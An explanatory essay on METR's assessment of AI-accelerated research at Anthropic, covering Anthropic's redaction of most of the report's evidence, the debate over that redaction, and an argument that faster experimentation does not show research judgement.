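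METR looked for signs that progress would soon run into limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It also warned of a significant risk that the acceleration would increase. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That forecast holds only if the rate itself keeps rising, which METR considers possible but has not measured.

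### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR says it could not describe, among other things, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

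Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had explained in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that its general policy is to show sensitive information to outside evaluators, who then share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

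McCandlish's reason is plausible, because competitors would like to know what made Anthropic's research faster. But the company was also preparing to sell its shares to the public, and outsiders can't judge whether each removal was necessary. METR said it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals. It also said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so publishing everything would not have ended the argument.

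There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People whose findings contradict their expectations are less likely to have read their own views into the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety rules. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

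In the same post, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to those rules. That analysis will help readers check METR's conclusion only if it includes some of the measures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

### Fast work on questions that people choose

The models behind these figures are superhuman in speed and number, since a model can write and test code for a well-specified experiment faster than any person, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi also quotes, points out that AI companies have stronger models and far more computing power than the public does. But METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when people and models were also working together. It did not compare a model with a researcher, so its figures do not show that any model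 has reached *AI 2027*'s milestone of a superhuman AI researcher.

They show even less about whether models can judge which research is worth doing, because running many experiments can make up for poor judgement. Suppose one idea in twenty works. A researcher with good judgement tests ten ideas a month, and one in five of the ideas she picks works, so she finds two on average. A team with AI agents tests forty ideas a month, chosen at random, and also finds two on average. Someone who saw only the ideas that worked could not tell who had chosen better.

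The difference shows when experiments are expensive. If each test needs a large training run and the company has enough chips for only ten a month, the researcher still finds two good ideas a month, while the random team finds one every two months. Judgement therefore matters most in decisions about the largest training runs, which a company can't repeat forty times.

A company could test this ability directly by having experienced researchers and a model each choose from the same list of proposals, giving both sets of choices the same computing power, and comparing the results months later. METR's assessment can't replace such a trial because people at Anthropic remained in control of the research throughout the period it covers.
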